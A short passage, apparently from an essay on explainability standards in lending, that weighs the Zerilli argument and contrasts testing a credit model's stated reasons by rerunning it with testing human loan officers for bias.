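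A defender of Zerilli and colleagues could answer that these are reasons to check human decisions more carefully, not to excuse them. Nisbett and Wilson found that position affected shoppers' choices without examining their brains, and a lender could find the effect of an accent by comparing how loan officers treat similar applicants. A lender that tests only its software for such influences may reject the software and keep officers who are more biased.

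The argument is persuasive against banning a model merely because nobody can follow its whole computation. It is less persuasive against asking lenders to check a model's stated reasons, because those are much easier to check than a loan officer's. The lender can change the debt to 8,750 and run the model again to see whether it approves the loan, but can't make an officer forget the application and decide again.
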